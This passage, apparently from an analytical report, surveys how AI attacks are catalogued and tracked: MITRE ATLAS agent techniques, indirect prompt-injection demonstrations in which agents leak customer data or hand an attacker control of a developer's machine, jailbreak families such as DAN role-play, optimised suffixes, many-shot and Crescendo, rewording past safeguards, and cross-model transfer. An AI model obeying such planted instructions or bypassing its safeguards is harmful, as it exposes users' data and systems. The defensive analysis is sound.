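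Since version 5.0.0, each technique also has a maturity grade for the evidence that it works:

- *Feasible* means that somebody has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated* means that it was effective in a red-team exercise (an authorised attack) or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- *Realized* means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Users can filter the catalogue by this grade to help set priorities (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). A company with little time might begin with the realized techniques. But the grade doesn't measure how often attackers use a technique, because one incident is enough for a technique to count as realized. That incident may also have involved a quite different kind of AI system from the company's own.

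A technique with a low grade can still be easy to carry out. MITRE grades searching journals and conference papers for information about a victim's AI as only feasible, although anyone with access to a library could do it. Grades can also differ between a technique and its sub-techniques. MITRE grades acquiring public AI artefacts as realized, but grades the sub-technique for datasets as only demonstrated. An analyst who applies the broader technique's grade to a sub-technique may therefore overstate the evidence for it.

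Case studies are similarly divided into exercises and incidents. In the July 2026 file, eight of the twelve case studies numbered 25 to 36 are exercises and four are incidents. The incidents involve stolen credentials for cloud-hosted models, malicious model files on Hugging Face, altered logos on phishing pages, and a deepfake tool for passing identity checks. The three cases built on indirect prompt injection, against Copilot, Bard and Slack's assistant, are all exercises by researchers. Twelve consecutive entries aren't a random sample, but the split is consistent with the shortage of confirmed victims elsewhere. CyberDefenders' description of the case studies as "real attacks on real systems" is easy to misread, because the attacks were all carried out, but often with permission or against a test system.

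### Techniques for attacking agents

Version 5.0.0 also added the first large set of ATLAS techniques aimed at agents. MITRE developed the set with Zenity, and they adapted techniques from Zenity's open-source matrix of attacks on agents.

One of Zenity's exercises, also an ATLAS case study, illustrates several of these techniques. The researchers built a customer service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one at the consultancy McKinsey. The agent read customers' requests from an inbox, looked up each customer's history and emailed the right consultant. They first used injections to find out what knowledge sources and tools the agent had, which matches the new technique Discover AI Agent Configuration. They then got it to retrieve private customer records (Data from AI Services) and send them out with its own email tool (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation). Microsoft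 fixed the issue, but MITRE warns in its entry that other prompts may still work.

Other additions include AI Agent Context Poisoning, which has one variant for the agent's memory, where it can affect later conversations, and another for a single conversation thread. A triggered prompt injection takes effect when the user does something or an event occurs. Further techniques cover changing an agent's configuration and finding passwords in that configuration or in documents the agent can search. MITRE also renamed an existing technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, to AI Agent Tool Invocation, so anyone searching old reports has to know both names or use the technique's identifier.

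A month later, in October 2025, MITRE created the Lateral Movement tactic to cover attackers who spread from one part of an AI environment to another. MITRE singles out agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. Cunningham and Dotter report that the Secure AI project, a group of companies working with MITRE, has helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies.

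The additions are useful to any company that runs agents, but they come partly from vendors. Zenity, which sells protection for agents, carried out some of the exercises and proposed techniques that describe them. That doesn't make the techniques wrong, and MITRE's maturity grades offer some protection against speculative ones. But if the catalogue lists many techniques in one area, that may reflect what contributors have studied more than what attackers have done.

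### Stages, tricks and what the attacker knows

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi, 2026) describes an attack as an operation rather than a piece of text. McHugh summarises its seven stages as initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on the objective. An attack can skip stages. EchoLeak, for example, needed little more than an email to get in and an image link to take data out. SpAIware, by contrast, wrote instructions into an assistant's memory, then sent data to the attacker continuously.

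Dividing an attack into stages helps a defender decide where to interrupt it. Against SpAIware, the company could block the write to memory, clear the memory later or stop the outgoing image requests. The scheme contains much less about how to recognise the text that started the attack, and McHugh's components help with that.

The kill-chain survey covers 36 studies and incidents. Attacks from 2023 involved two or three stages of the chain, while many of the later ones, up to early 2026, involved four or more. McHugh cites this as evidence that attackers succeed by recombining components. Part of the growth may also come from researchers building more ambitious demonstrations, or from products that give an attacker more to do once inside. Because the survey mixes studies with incidents, it can't separate these explanations.

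The security company CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* describes the techniques themselves in much more detail, listing more than 220 by name. In July 2026, the company announced 18 additions to what it calls the industry's largest taxonomy of its kind (CrowdStrike, 2026). Each method has a structured identifier and belongs to a broad class that teams can learn quickly. One class, evasive approaches, includes encoding an instruction or splitting it into fragments.

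That level of detail suits a team testing whether its filters catch each method. It is less suitable for judging risk, because the number of names doesn't show how often attackers use any of them. Long lists are also harder to apply consistently, since two analysts may recognise the same evasive approach but choose different entries for it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025), from the American standards agency NIST, covers a wider field. It classifies attacks by the stage of the AI system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Krawczyk and colleagues explain the usual levels of knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, they can only observe the output for a given input. Grey-box attacks rely on similarities between models.

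These categories help a company decide whether a laboratory result applies to it. An attack that needs the model's weights may be a serious risk for a company that runs a publicly downloadable model but harder to carry out against one that rents a closed model. EchoLeak required no access to the weights. The attacker only needed to know how Copilot retrieved mail and handled links, which a record of the model's weaknesses would not include.

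### What the case databases can supply

An analyst who has labelled an attack will want to know whether it has happened before. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) should in principle help with flaws, but its few vulnerability entries all date from 2022 and 2023, and Krawczyk and colleagues found only two reports from 2025 and none from 2024. One of the two, which they reproduce, describes a real defect but not an attack: a model rates the sentiment of neutral phrases differently depending on the country they mention. AVID covers security, ethics and performance together, and they say it concentrates on model development and does not currently cover operation, when most prompt injections happen. Its taxonomy may still help an analyst name a type of flaw, but a search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that the flaw is new.

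The AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports in March 2026, about four per incident, so an analyst can often compare several accounts of the same event. Nearly every entry has a title, description and date, and identifies the system involved, the organisation that allegedly deployed it and the people harmed. Fields for the attacker's intent, the type of failure and the affected sector are optional and usually empty. An analyst can therefore search for a product by name but can't reliably find every case in which an outsider manipulated an agent. Reading all 1,366 descriptions, at two minutes each, would take about 45 hours.

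The database also defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm. A flaw that researchers report before anyone exploits it may only qualify as an "issue", the database's term for a potential harm. The database is therefore a better source on consequences than on techniques, and a poor source of early warnings.

Statistics drawn from these collections need to be checked against the size of the collections. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", of which 53.6% targeted models, 35.2% data and 11.2% deployment. The attacks can't all be ATLAS case studies, since ATLAS had only 57 in May 2026. Without knowing where the other records came from, an analyst shouldn't use the percentages to decide what to protect first.

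The collections are more useful together. MITRE's case study of "LLM jacking", in which criminals use stolen credentials to run cloud-hosted models at the victim's expense, links to the AI Incident Database's entry and to three reports by Sysdig, the security company that discovered the practice. It gives a worst-case cost of $46,000 a day for one model. But the case study covers only Sysdig's first report, and an April 2025 note in it describes the attack as "ongoing and evolving". An analyst who needs to know the criminals' current methods has to follow the links to the later reports.

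## How are jailbreak families identified and followed over time?

Records of jailbreaks go out of date even faster than case studies, because users copy a prompt that works, change parts of it and repost it. An analyst who files every version separately soon has thousands of entries and still can't tell whether any of them is new. A *jailbreak family* is a group of jailbreaks that use the same mechanism to get past a model's refusals, however different their wording.

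Separating the reusable trick in a prompt from the harmful request helps to find the mechanism. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls the trick the exploit and the request the payload. The family depends only on the exploit, so prompts that use the same story about a character without rules belong to the same family, whether they request malware or a threatening letter.

### Three hard cases

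An English role-play prompt translated into Italian for an Italian model stays in the role-play family, because the role is still what gets the model to comply. But if a user translates a bare harmful request into a language that the model's safety training barely covered, the translation itself is the jailbreak technique. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) treat such low-resource languages as a separate case and note that they can make safety filters much less effective. An analyst can check by sending the original English version; if it works equally well, the translation added nothing.

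Prompts that combine two mechanisms are harder to classify, and the main schemes label them differently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives each attack one label, for its dominant mechanism. This prevents double counting, but somebody has to decide which mechanism dominates. Giarrusso and colleagues allow several labels, and conversations in their data that used any technique average nearly two. Several labels seem better for tracking, because attackers often add a new mechanism to an old prompt. With one label per prompt, the old family can then appear to die out when attackers are still using it in combination with another.

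In the third case, a program rewrites a role-play prompt until it shares no words with its source. If the new version still works by giving the model a role, it belongs to the same family. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), whose taxonomy covers prompt injections, follows this principle by classifying texts by how they are built, regardless of how they were found. Giarrusso and colleagues instead put prompts that rely mainly on ready-made, machine-optimised triggers in a separate "automatic" category. That makes sense for strings of apparent gibberish, since nobody can tell how they work by reading them, but a readable role-play prompt works the same way whether a person or a program wrote it.

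### Gathering prompts and grouping them by text

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), presented at the 2024 CCS security conference, is the historical baseline. Shen, Chen and colleagues collected prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three prompt-sharing websites, and added two open datasets. They mostly relied on users' own tags, such as "Jailbreak", to pick out candidates. Of the 15,140 prompts they extracted, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts. Three people independently checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks (kappa = 0.925).

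That agreement depends on a broad definition of a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues later reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks in the study's public dataset, which has more entries than the paper reports. They accepted only 938 (35%) because they used a narrower definition, which required an exploit to work with any harmful request. Many of the rejected prompts were long role-play stories written to obtain one particular kind of explicit content.

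Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by how many single-character edits it takes to turn one into another. They linked pairs with a similarity above 0.5, then used an algorithm that finds densely linked clusters. This gave 131 clusters, which they call communities. About 91% have fewer than nine prompts, and on average these smaller communities appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger communities averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days.

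Part of the difference between the lifetimes of 42 and 208 days comes from how the groups were divided, because a community with only two or three prompts will usually have a short span between the first and the last. Two of the eleven largest communities were last seen on 17 and 18 December 2023, days before the collection ended, and may have continued for much longer.

These communities are also not families in the sense used here. At least three of the eleven largest rely on roles or fiction: one turns the chatbot into a character, another introduces two characters with opposite views, and a third sets up a fictional machine. Edit distance separates them because their texts differ, and it would also separate a prompt from its translation.

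Comparing prompts by meaning rather than by characters solves the translation problem, but it will group jailbreaks with ordinary prompts that resemble them. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks resemble ordinary prompts for role-playing games. Damianakis and Psounis instructed a program that groups texts by meaning to represent how a prompt is built rather than what it asks for. With this instruction, the agreement between the program's clusters and their mechanism labels was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, clearly better than without it. At least for prompt injections, that is accurate enough to suggest groups, but a person still needs to check them.

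### Labelling by mechanism

Giarrusso and colleagues started from attack mechanisms and drew up seven families from earlier research. They refined these during an exercise with 48 master's students in Rome and labelled the resulting conversations by hand. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva, a small model trained on Italian and English. Attacks succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations (13.6%). The rows below overlap because most conversations have several labels.

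| Family | What the prompt does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role, or presents the request as a story, game or research | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets another instruction against the model's safety training, such as a ban on refusing | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a long or complicated task | 289 | 13.1% |
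| Persuasion | Uses arguments, authority, emotion or pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Fills the conversation with false premises, bad examples or gradual steps | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the request's spelling, language or format | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model is in an administrator or unrestricted mode | 100 | 11.0% |

Two of these names could mislead readers who compare reports. "Data poisoning" here means corrupting the conversation rather than the training data, and "privilege escalation" requires only a claim to higher privileges, whereas ATLAS requires a real gain. The ranking by success rate is weak evidence, because with 198 conversations chance could easily produce the gap between 17.2% and 15.1%. The counts cover what students in one course tried on one small model, which may not resemble what attackers do elsewhere.

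In the same exercise, the taxonomy raised GPT-5's detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%, which is the result McHugh cites. GPT-5 saw only the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded. Thirteen conversations changed from missed to detected and two changed the other way, a split that would occur less than 1% of the time if the taxonomy made no difference. But the test contained no harmless conversations, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%, and the results can't be used to measure how many false alarms the taxonomy adds.

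In a second test, which matters more for tracking, GPT-5 had to name the techniques in a conversation. It found 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. So GPT-5 could often tell that something was a jailbreak, but rarely which kind. If an organisation used it to sort incoming prompts into families, the trend lines would be unreliable, and sorting errors could easily look like changes in attackers' behaviour.

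### The main families since 2023

Role-play is the oldest of the widely shared families. Shen and colleagues first saw the DAN prompt, which tells the chatbot to play a character without rules, on Reddit on 8 January 2023. By 8 February, users were posting versions that combined the role with a fictitious developer mode, false claims about the model's history and a ban on refusing to answer. These versions averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the original group.

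Shen and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts from the eleven largest communities on the ChatGPT version released on 6 November 2023. About 71% of the prompts now succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The researchers infer that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard.

Optimised suffixes came from researchers rather than forums. In 2023, Zou and colleagues described an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a request. The string often reads as nonsense and can also work on models other than the one used in the search. Piet and colleagues considered such attacks rare among ordinary users because they take computing power and expertise, although copying a finished suffix requires neither. In the Rome exercise, students could try ready-made triggers, which had the highest success rate of any category, at 23.5% (12 of 51).

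Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking in 2024. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the question they want answered. Models' ability to learn from examples in their input is normally useful, but here it leads them to comply.

In 2024, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described Crescendo, in which the attacker begins with harmless questions and moves towards the goal over several turns. A filter that examines each message separately may flag none of them. Li and colleagues reported the same year that existing defences did not withstand human attackers who used several turns. When the students in Rome used gradual escalation without another technique, it succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations, more than twice the overall rate.

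Prompts posing as configuration files put the request inside something that looks like settings, a policy or structured data. Damianakis and Psounis call the mechanism structural spoofing, in which the text imitates a source that the model has learned to obey, such as its developer's instructions. Giarrusso and colleagues describe a similar technique that hides requests in code comments or data fields, and Maple and colleagues have a "wrappers and schemas" category. Both cover more than configuration files, so their figures don't measure this family alone.

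The benchmark from Maple and colleagues is the most recent evidence on which of these mechanisms still work. MLCommons, an industry consortium, sorts single-message jailbreaks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. For results published in October 2026, the team sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Rewriting the prompts raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. The two most successful categories were wrappers and schemas, and role-play and template prompts, which still worked nearly four years after DAN. The benchmark excludes attacks over several turns, and its results may not hold for commercial chatbots with additional filters.

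Developers can train a model further on known jailbreaks, but Piet and colleagues note that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months out of date. A separate filter is quicker to update. Developers can also train a model to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse any request written that way, including harmless ones. Maple and colleagues suggest that such training is one possible reason three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when not, although the models may also have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or the automated judges may have made mistakes.

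Many of the attacks that appeared in 2025 and 2026 seem to use known mechanisms with new delivery methods and more automation. Damianakis and Psounis argue that instructions planted in tool descriptions, an agent's memory or messages between agents use familiar constructions in new channels. They designed their taxonomy to disregard the channel, which made this conclusion likely. Even so, a defender who already tracks role-play and structural spoofing shouldn't have to start over when either arrives through a tool.

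### Are single prompts giving way to workflows?

The security company Bitsight believes that a larger change is under way, with jailbreaks becoming "repeatable workflows" (*From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks*). In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens describes research from July 2025 to July 2026 on forums, GitHub repositories, Telegram channels, direct messages and marketplace-like conversations. Users there were disguising requests, comparing several models, routing requests between them and automatically retrying after a refusal. *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* adds that buyers and sellers are interested in private prompts, uncensored models and stolen access.

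If that is right, defenders would do better to track the program that produces and tests variants, since any single prompt is disposable. In Bianco's terms, they would be moving up from tracking something like a file hash to tracking the attacker's tools.

Bitsight has presented thin evidence for the shift, however. Neither Stevens's article nor the summary gives the number of posts, channels or prompts, or explains how analysts chose the sources and decided what counted as a workflow. Showing a trend requires at least two figures, such as the share of posts offering a workflow in July 2025 and in July 2026. Stevens also reports that old prompts still circulate, including one advertised on the site DarkForums since 2023. Repeated refinement is not new either. Shen and colleagues had already found 28 accounts that worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days in 2023, and users who packaged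 prompts and models together as a service.

Bitsight sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in describing the threat as constantly changing. Its observations may still be accurate, and researchers who study only public websites would miss much of what happens in private channels. Its list of techniques is a reasonable guide to what some attackers are trying, but it doesn't establish how many have stopped using single prompts. Some of the supporting examples also concern criminals using AI to break into other systems rather than jailbreaking.

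### Measuring change

The simplest measures are the dates when a family was first and last seen, which depend on where people look. In Shen and colleagues' data, prompts reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One group of prompts, "Anarchy", took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked each other to keep it off public sites. An analyst who watched only Reddit would have dated it almost five months late.

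A family's share of observed attempts shows whether it is becoming more or less common relative to other families. Suppose a company records 50 role-play attempts out of 100 jailbreaks in January, and 100 out of 400 in June. Role-play has doubled in number but fallen from 50% to 25% of the total, so reporting only one of these figures would mislead. A change in the mix of sources can also change the share. From September 2023, websites supplied about three quarters or more of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected, and two of the large groups appeared on only one website, FlowGPT. Families popular on FlowGPT would seem to grow simply because more of the sample came from that site.

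Another approach is to train a detector on old jailbreaks and measure how quickly it gets worse at catching new ones. Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of a ten-month dataset from 2023. Without updates, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels largely prevented this increase, which suggests that most of the change in jailbreaks was gradual.

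These figures come partly from a simulation. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 exploits on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on prompts. For each day, the team drew ten exploits, favouring those with many or fast-growing votes, and paired them with different harmful requests. They treated an exploit as new on the day its votes peaked, which could be well after it was posted. The detector's decline therefore reflects changing popularity as well as new exploits, and may be faster or slower than a company would see in its own traffic.

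The decline was much sharper for families absent from the training data. Even with regular retraining, the detector caught only 14% of successful attacks using one kind of optimised suffix and 10% of those from AutoDAN, another automated method. Piet and colleagues built a second system to detect such attacks by their effects rather than their wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system removes the harmful request from the prompt and inserts ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers cover at least five kinds, it flags the prompt as a reusable jailbreak. This caught 79% of the suffix attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. The system takes too much computation to run on every message and misses jailbreaks written for a single request, but it can alert an analyst to a family that nobody has described yet.

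*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) questions whether attackers are becoming more sophisticated. The researchers compiled more than two million conversations and analysed a sample of about 104,000 with measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability. Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than other conversations. In the one dataset that allowed a comparison over time, the complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same, while the toxicity of the model's answers fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower.

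This is a reason to be cautious about claims of an endless arms race, but it provides little information about jailbreak families. Creo and colleagues count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's messages and the answers are toxic, whatever technique the user tried. Their measure therefore includes rude exchanges and may miss politely worded jailbreaks that yield dangerous instructions. Shen and colleagues instead collected prompts that users themselves called jailbreaks, which may explain why they found jailbreaks to be 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts and growing longer. Both studies mostly cover prompts that people typed by hand, so neither can rule out the automated workflows that Bitsight reports from later years.

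### When the wording disappears but the family does not

The original DAN group stopped spreading in October 2023, and Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's repeated fixes were the cause. But when the researchers reworded the most effective prompts, the new ChatGPT safeguard stopped fewer of them. The success rate rose from 47.7% with the original text to 51.7% with 1% of the words changed, 77.8% with 5% and 85.7% with 10%. OpenAI had mostly blocked particular wordings, so anyone tracking the group only by its text would have recorded the end of a threat whose mechanism still worked.

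A jailbreak mechanism can survive under new wording, but a prompt can also keep circulating after it stops working. The old prompt on DarkForums is still on offer, for example, but that is not evidence that it works on any current model.

A tracker could avoid both mistakes by recording when a wording was last seen, when it last worked and on which model version, and when the mechanism last worked with new wording. Only the last date can show that a family is in decline, and finding it requires regular testing as well as watching forums. Even a long run of failures shows only that these testers could not rewrite the attack to work on the models they tested.

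### What a tracker's entry contains

Public trackers began as places to share prompts. An entry on AIPRM, a browser extension for ChatGPT, gives the prompt's source, author, creation time, title, description and full text. FlowGPT adds users' tags and the model that the prompt is for. JailbreakChat stored each prompt with a placeholder for the harmful request and counted upvotes and downvotes. The votes were only a rough measure of whether a prompt worked, because voters could be using different versions of ChatGPT and asking for different things. Shen and colleagues say that the site stopped updating after May 2023, though archived copies run to late December. Trackers maintained by enthusiasts can disappear like this, which ends the record of a family even if attackers are still using it.

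Researchers' collections are better for comparing mechanisms. Giarrusso and colleagues have published their labelled conversations, and Piet and colleagues their dated prompts, but both are snapshots. MLCommons publishes its taxonomy and overall results but withholds the prompts to limit misuse and stop developers from training on them. Defenders can use the published material to learn which mechanisms still work, but they can't search it for a prompt found in a log.

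Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers to report weaknesses in AI models, covers more than the old jailbreak sites. Stevens describes a demonstration in which 0DIN's researchers prepared an ordinary-looking GitHub repository. When the coding agent Claude Code worked through the repository's setup, its contents led the agent to open a connection that gave an attacker control of the developer's machine. Like EchoLeak, this was an indirect injection that used permissions the agent already had. An entry for it therefore needs to record what the agent was allowed to do, which the description of a jailbreak family leaves out.

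## Does a jailbreak that works on one model work on another?

A report of a jailbreak or an injection usually covers one model on one date. Readers may be running a different model, a later version, or the same version with different instructions and filters. An attack *transfers* if it was found on one model and also works on another. The question of whether jailbreaks transfer dates from Zou and colleagues' 2023 work on optimised suffixes.

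Researchers measure transfer by taking attacks that succeeded on a source model, sending the same text to a target model and calculating the *attack success rate* there. This rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal under stated conditions.

### Results from the red-teaming competitions

The best evidence on agents comes from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people planted instructions in the emails, files and web pages that agents were reading. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The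 team then selected 2,679 of these and reran them on the same models and two others.

| Attacks that had broken | Success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate on other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% (rerun on the same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | 12–69% (range includes Opus 4.5) |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

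Transfer therefore depends heavily on direction. An attack that broke the most robust model usually had a good chance of working on the rest, while attacks that broke a weak model rarely worked on a robust one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the same pattern in an earlier competition with 22 models and 1.8 million attempts, and adds that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. The summary of a talk by Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, says that 15–50% of attacks transfer, but that single range doesn't show how transfer differs by direction.

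Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Participants could also produce the pattern by taking attacks that already worked on several models and adapting them until they broke Opus 4.5. The researchers acknowledge that such copying may inflate their figures. The top row is also based on only 44 attacks.

Some attacks work across many models and scenarios. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A report of such a template deserves attention even from companies that run none of the models listed in it.

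The competition tested models without the vendors' separate filters, and attackers could see the conversation they were trying to hijack. Real attackers would usually know less and face more defences. Many of the tested models are also no longer current, although the competition recurs, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Who decides that an attack worked?

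Success rates from different studies are often impossible to compare. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models and judged the answers in three ways. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, when a program judged the answers by looking for refusal phrases. The same attack had the lowest rate, 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 answers that the researchers checked by hand, the model had only translated the request back into English.

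A lenient judge also inflates measured transfer, because it counts an evasive or garbled answer from the target as a success. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) warn that weak judges substantially overstate transfer. One remedy is to require several judges to agree. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) accepted a jailbreak only if four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful. Depending on the attack and target, the panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes the initial scorer flagged.

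Results also depend on which requests are tested. Franco found Anthropic's Opus 4.8 weaker on technical requests such as ransomware and the newer Fable 5.1 weaker on requests for psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of persuasion attacks succeeded. A company that tested only one of these subjects could easily choose the wrong model for the other.

The word "jailbreak" can refer to different results. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It reports numerous universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Franco still obtained harmful answers from Fable 5 on 5.0% of requests by using a program that tailored the attack to each one. Both results can be true because the leaderboard's finding covers only universal jailbreaks.

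For the same reasons, Maple and colleagues warn against comparing the two releases of their benchmark. Jailbreaking raised the rate of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points in the earlier release and 7.6 in the later one, but the models, requests, attacks and judges all changed between the two.

### How 5% becomes 64%

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For an attack that works 5% of the time, the chance over 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Two reports can therefore give very different success rates for the same attack if one counts single attempts and the other counts any success within 20 attempts.

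The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues measured a 64% success rate for an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request and 32% for one that wraps it in science fiction. When they cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and allowed the fiction attack five answers instead of one, the rates became 16% and 66%. In another test, they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model, without a jailbreak. It refused all of them when asked once, but when they asked each 100 times, the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

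Real attempts are rarely independent, however. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that a single injection attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula predicts about 38% success within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Differences in difficulty would explain this gap. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the others. Its average success rate is 5%, but 20 attempts per task would break only about 44% of the tasks, because repetition doesn't help where the attack never works. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

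A collection of different attacks is more dangerous than one attack repeated. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a single query from a set of proven attacks got agents to break their rules in 20–60% of the test behaviours. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models, including two that were not in the paper's competition.

### Why related models share weaknesses

Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models and compared all 380 ordered pairs. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another if it was strong on the first and the two models represented text similarly. They measured this similarity by finding the nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's internal representations, then calculating how much the two models' sets of neighbours overlapped. No very similar pair had weak transfer,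 though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer.

The researchers then made models more alike through *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another's answers. They trained the imitating model only on the target's answers to harmless requests. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks found on the imitating model worked better on the target after this training. An attacker could therefore prepare attacks on a private copy without sending the commercial model any suspicious requests.

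Shared training data seems to matter less than one might expect for whether a jailbreak works on another model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models. For each of 25 datasets, they took three models from separate runs of pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They then compared how often each version answered about 3,200 jailbreak prompts instead of refusing.

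Models from the same pretraining run had almost identical weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 between separate runs on the same data and to 0.779 between models trained on different data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates remained so in 67% of pairs that shared a run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. Even so, the prompts that worked best on one model worked only 7–8% less often on a model from another run. These models have at most a billion parameters and share one design, so the gaps between commercial models may well be larger.

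Studies also find that optimised suffixes transfer better between related models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes made for individual tasks on a small Qwen model worked 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on a larger Qwen model and 1.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) found high transfer between merged models built from the same base and much weaker transfer across different bases. A company that runs a modified open-weight model should therefore look for reports about the base model as well as the modified version.

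### The same model behind a different prompt

An attack can work on one company's product and fail on another's even when both use the same model, because each company adds its own instructions. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed injections that people had written against other models. The test scenario contained two warnings not to follow instructions in outside content. The attacks worked 7.0% of the time with both warnings in place and 25.4% of the time with neither. Either warning alone kept the rate close to 7%.

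Forged conversation turns and tool commands accounted for at least 90% of the successes, while disguised or encoded instructions transferred only about 0.4% of the time. The surrounding prompt can change the rate more than threefold, so a report that names the mechanism but omits that prompt is incomplete.

### Updates, retired versions and fine-tuning

Newer versions of a model are often, but not always, harder to jailbreak. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer ones. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), automated attacks on four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma succeeded 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% of the time. Franco measured success rates of 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for the later Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1. He used a different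 model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so a better attacker may explain part of that increase.

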